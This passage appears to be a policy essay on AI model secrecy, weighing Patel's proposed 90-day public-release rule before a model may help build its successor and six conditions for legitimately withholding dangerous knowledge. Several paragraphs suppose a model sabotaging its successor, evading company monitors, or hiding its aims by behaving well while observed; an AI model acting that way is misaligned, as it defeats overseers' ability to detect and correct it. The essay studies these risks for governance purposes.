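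The two positions are consistent if "in everyone's hands" means hosted access. But hosted access lets many people use AI while the company that runs it keeps control. If OpenAI runs the only model that can design the shells, it can refuse any user, even if a billion people use the model. With an open-weight model, nobody can refuse users, which the companies consider the danger and supporters of open models consider the main attraction. The computer scientist Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a former White House adviser, told Axios that losing access to Chinese open models would be a big problem for research, because scientists can study and modify them more freely than closed ones.

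The companies may be right about the danger even though they would profit from the rules. One test of their sincerity is whether they accept similar scrutiny of their own models. Anthropic supported a version of a Massachusetts bill that required independent tests for catastrophic risks every six months, with public reports and penalties. OpenAI endorsed a later version without those requirements. At the time, the United States had no detailed safety standards for its own companies' models, so open and closed models did not have to pass a common test.

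### Patel's rule for secret models

Patel proposes that no model may help build its successor until the public has had it for at least 90 days, which would take part of the decision away from the companies. This amends Amodei's suggestion of a legal waiting period, perhaps 60 to 90 days at first and much longer later, before a developer could use a new model to develop a better one. Amodei's version would let the developer keep the model secret while it waited, but Patel would require the developer to release it.

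He expects four benefits. Developers would learn from public use how to align their models better. Citizens and governments would see how capable AI had become. The leading company would find it harder to concentrate power, and all companies would have less reason to race.

Under the rule, companies could still take their time over safeguards before a release, and could train the public version to refuse advanced AI research so that foreign rivals couldn't use it to catch up. Anthropic, for example, could have used Mythos for its own research as long as Fable, the version with stronger safeguards, was on sale.

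AdamYedidia (2026), in *Dwarkesh on public model release*, quotes some of Patel's evidence that companies increasingly work for themselves. It comes from a leaked letter in which the investment fund Situational Awareness says that Anthropic now accounts for about a third of all use of Claude, up from less than a tenth in the first half of the year. The fund also estimates that more than 70 per cent of Anthropic's computing power goes into training, experiments and its own use of Claude.

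One objection is that some models may be too dangerous for the public, because determined users will trick them into helping with weapons. Patel compares a company that keeps such a model for its own research to someone who thinks a pit bull is too dangerous for the park and leaves it at home with the baby. He argues that if the company's monitors can't catch a model helping to make a bioweapon, they also can't catch one sabotaging its successor.

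This is a good reply to worries about monitoring or the model's own aims, but a weaker one to worries about users. A model that honestly did whatever anyone asked would be safe among careful researchers but disastrous in public. Patel claims that before a company lets a model build its successor, it must solve every problem it would have to solve for a public release, but resistance to malicious users seems to be an exception.

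AdamYedidia thinks the rule would be a big improvement, though he would rather stop frontier development altogether. He doubts that a trouble-free release would show that a model can safely build its successor. Suppose there is a 20 per cent chance that a model would sabotage its successor, and that three quarters of models that would do so would behave well in public for 90 days. If safe models always behave well, a trouble-free release lowers the chance of sabotage only from 20 to about 16 per cent. A model that hides its aims would be especially likely to behave well during those 90 days.

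A leader that uses its AI to build the next one also couldn't follow the rule and still share only outcomes. It would have to let the public question the model, and rivals could train on the replies even if the model refused to discuss AI research. The leader would also lose time to any foreign rival that ignored the rule. Patel wants the rule to bind the whole industry, which would require governments to agree. The rule wouldn't make the leader publish the shell method, because the public version of the model could refuse to explain it.

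### Six conditions for legitimate withholding

A better test of legitimacy than the decision-maker's good intentions is whether the secrecy meets conditions that others can check:

1. **A public mandate.** A law or treaty gives the decision-maker the authority to withhold knowledge of this kind.
2. **A stated and reviewable reason.** The public learns what sort of harm the secrecy prevents, and independent experts see enough to judge whether the danger is real.
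3. **Limits to the dangerous part.** Everything that can safely be published comes out.
4. **An end date.** The secrecy lapses unless the decision-maker justifies it again.
5. **A say for recipients.** The people who depend on the outcome can influence the decision before it is final.
6. **A route of appeal.** Somebody independent can overturn it.

An American law already meets several of these conditions. Under the Invention Secrecy Act of 1951, the government can order an inventor to keep a patent application secret if publication would harm national security. An order lasts at most a year, and the inventor can appeal and claim compensation. But the government can renew orders. In recent years more than 5,000 have been in force, though it issues only about a hundred new ones a year, so most are renewals. An end date does little to limit secrecy if renewal is routine. People who might have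 benefited from the invention have no say, and usually don't know it exists.

More of the affected people were heard in a 2011 dispute over bird flu research. Two teams had altered the virus so that it could spread through the air between ferrets. In December an American advisory board recommended that the journals *Science* and *Nature* leave out the details. Health officials in other countries wanted them, partly to recognise dangerous mutations there. In February 2012, experts convened by the World Health Organization favoured full publication after a delay and saw no practical way to give the details only to those who needed them. The American board then reversed its advice on revised versions of the papers, and both had appeared in full by June. The reason for withholding was public, but the board could only advise, and the journals made the final decision.

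### The same cure in three hands

The table applies the conditions to three owners of the shell method: a company, a single democratic state, and an international body that does not yet exist.

| Condition | Company | Single state | International body |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public mandate | None, unless a law grants it | From its own citizens only | From its member states, if a treaty grants it |
| Reviewable reason | Only if it admits outside experts | Yes, though courts often defer on security | Yes, if members trust its experts |
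| Only the dangerous part | Tempted to keep what is profitable | Tempted to keep what is useful in war | Less to gain from keeping too much |
| End date | Can extend it at will | By law, but renewal may become routine | By treaty, perhaps with a vote to renew |
| Say for recipients | As customers | For citizens, not foreigners | Through their governments |
| Route of appeal | Hardly any | For citizens, rarely for foreigners | Only if the treaty creates a court |

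The company does worst, but it could do better by publishing the trial results and manufacturing instructions and letting outside experts examine its reasons for hiding the design method. In his second essay, Amodei proposes a law requiring evaluators to work inside AI companies with access like an employee's, and Anthropic has begun doing this voluntarily. These evaluators could review a decision to withhold, but if the company chose them and could dismiss them, they would only be advising it on its own decision.

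A democratic state has a mandate from its own citizens, but cancer patients abroad have no vote there. The state can use their need for the cure to put pressure on their governments, and that power is domination in Pettit's sense even if the state never uses it. Its own citizens also have something to fear, because a government that alone knew how to design the shells could use the method to develop a weapon, even though the method was withheld to prevent dangerous uses. *Model access for third parties* mentions a broader worry about governments having much better access to AI than the public.

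An international body could meet all six conditions, but it would have drawbacks. More people would know the secret. If 20 reviewers saw the whole method and each had a 1 per cent chance of leaking it, the chance of a leak would be about 18 per cent, so most of them should see only an analysis of the danger. A powerful member might veto publication to protect its own drug companies. A government also may not represent its patients well, particularly if they can't vote it out.

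A company that discovered the shell method today couldn't wait for a treaty. It could reasonably claim a temporary power like the one police have to hold a suspect until a judge hears the case. It would report the danger to public authorities at once, keep the method secret for perhaps 90 days, and then leave the decision to them. At present, probably only the company's own government would have the power to take over, so patients in other countries would still have no say.
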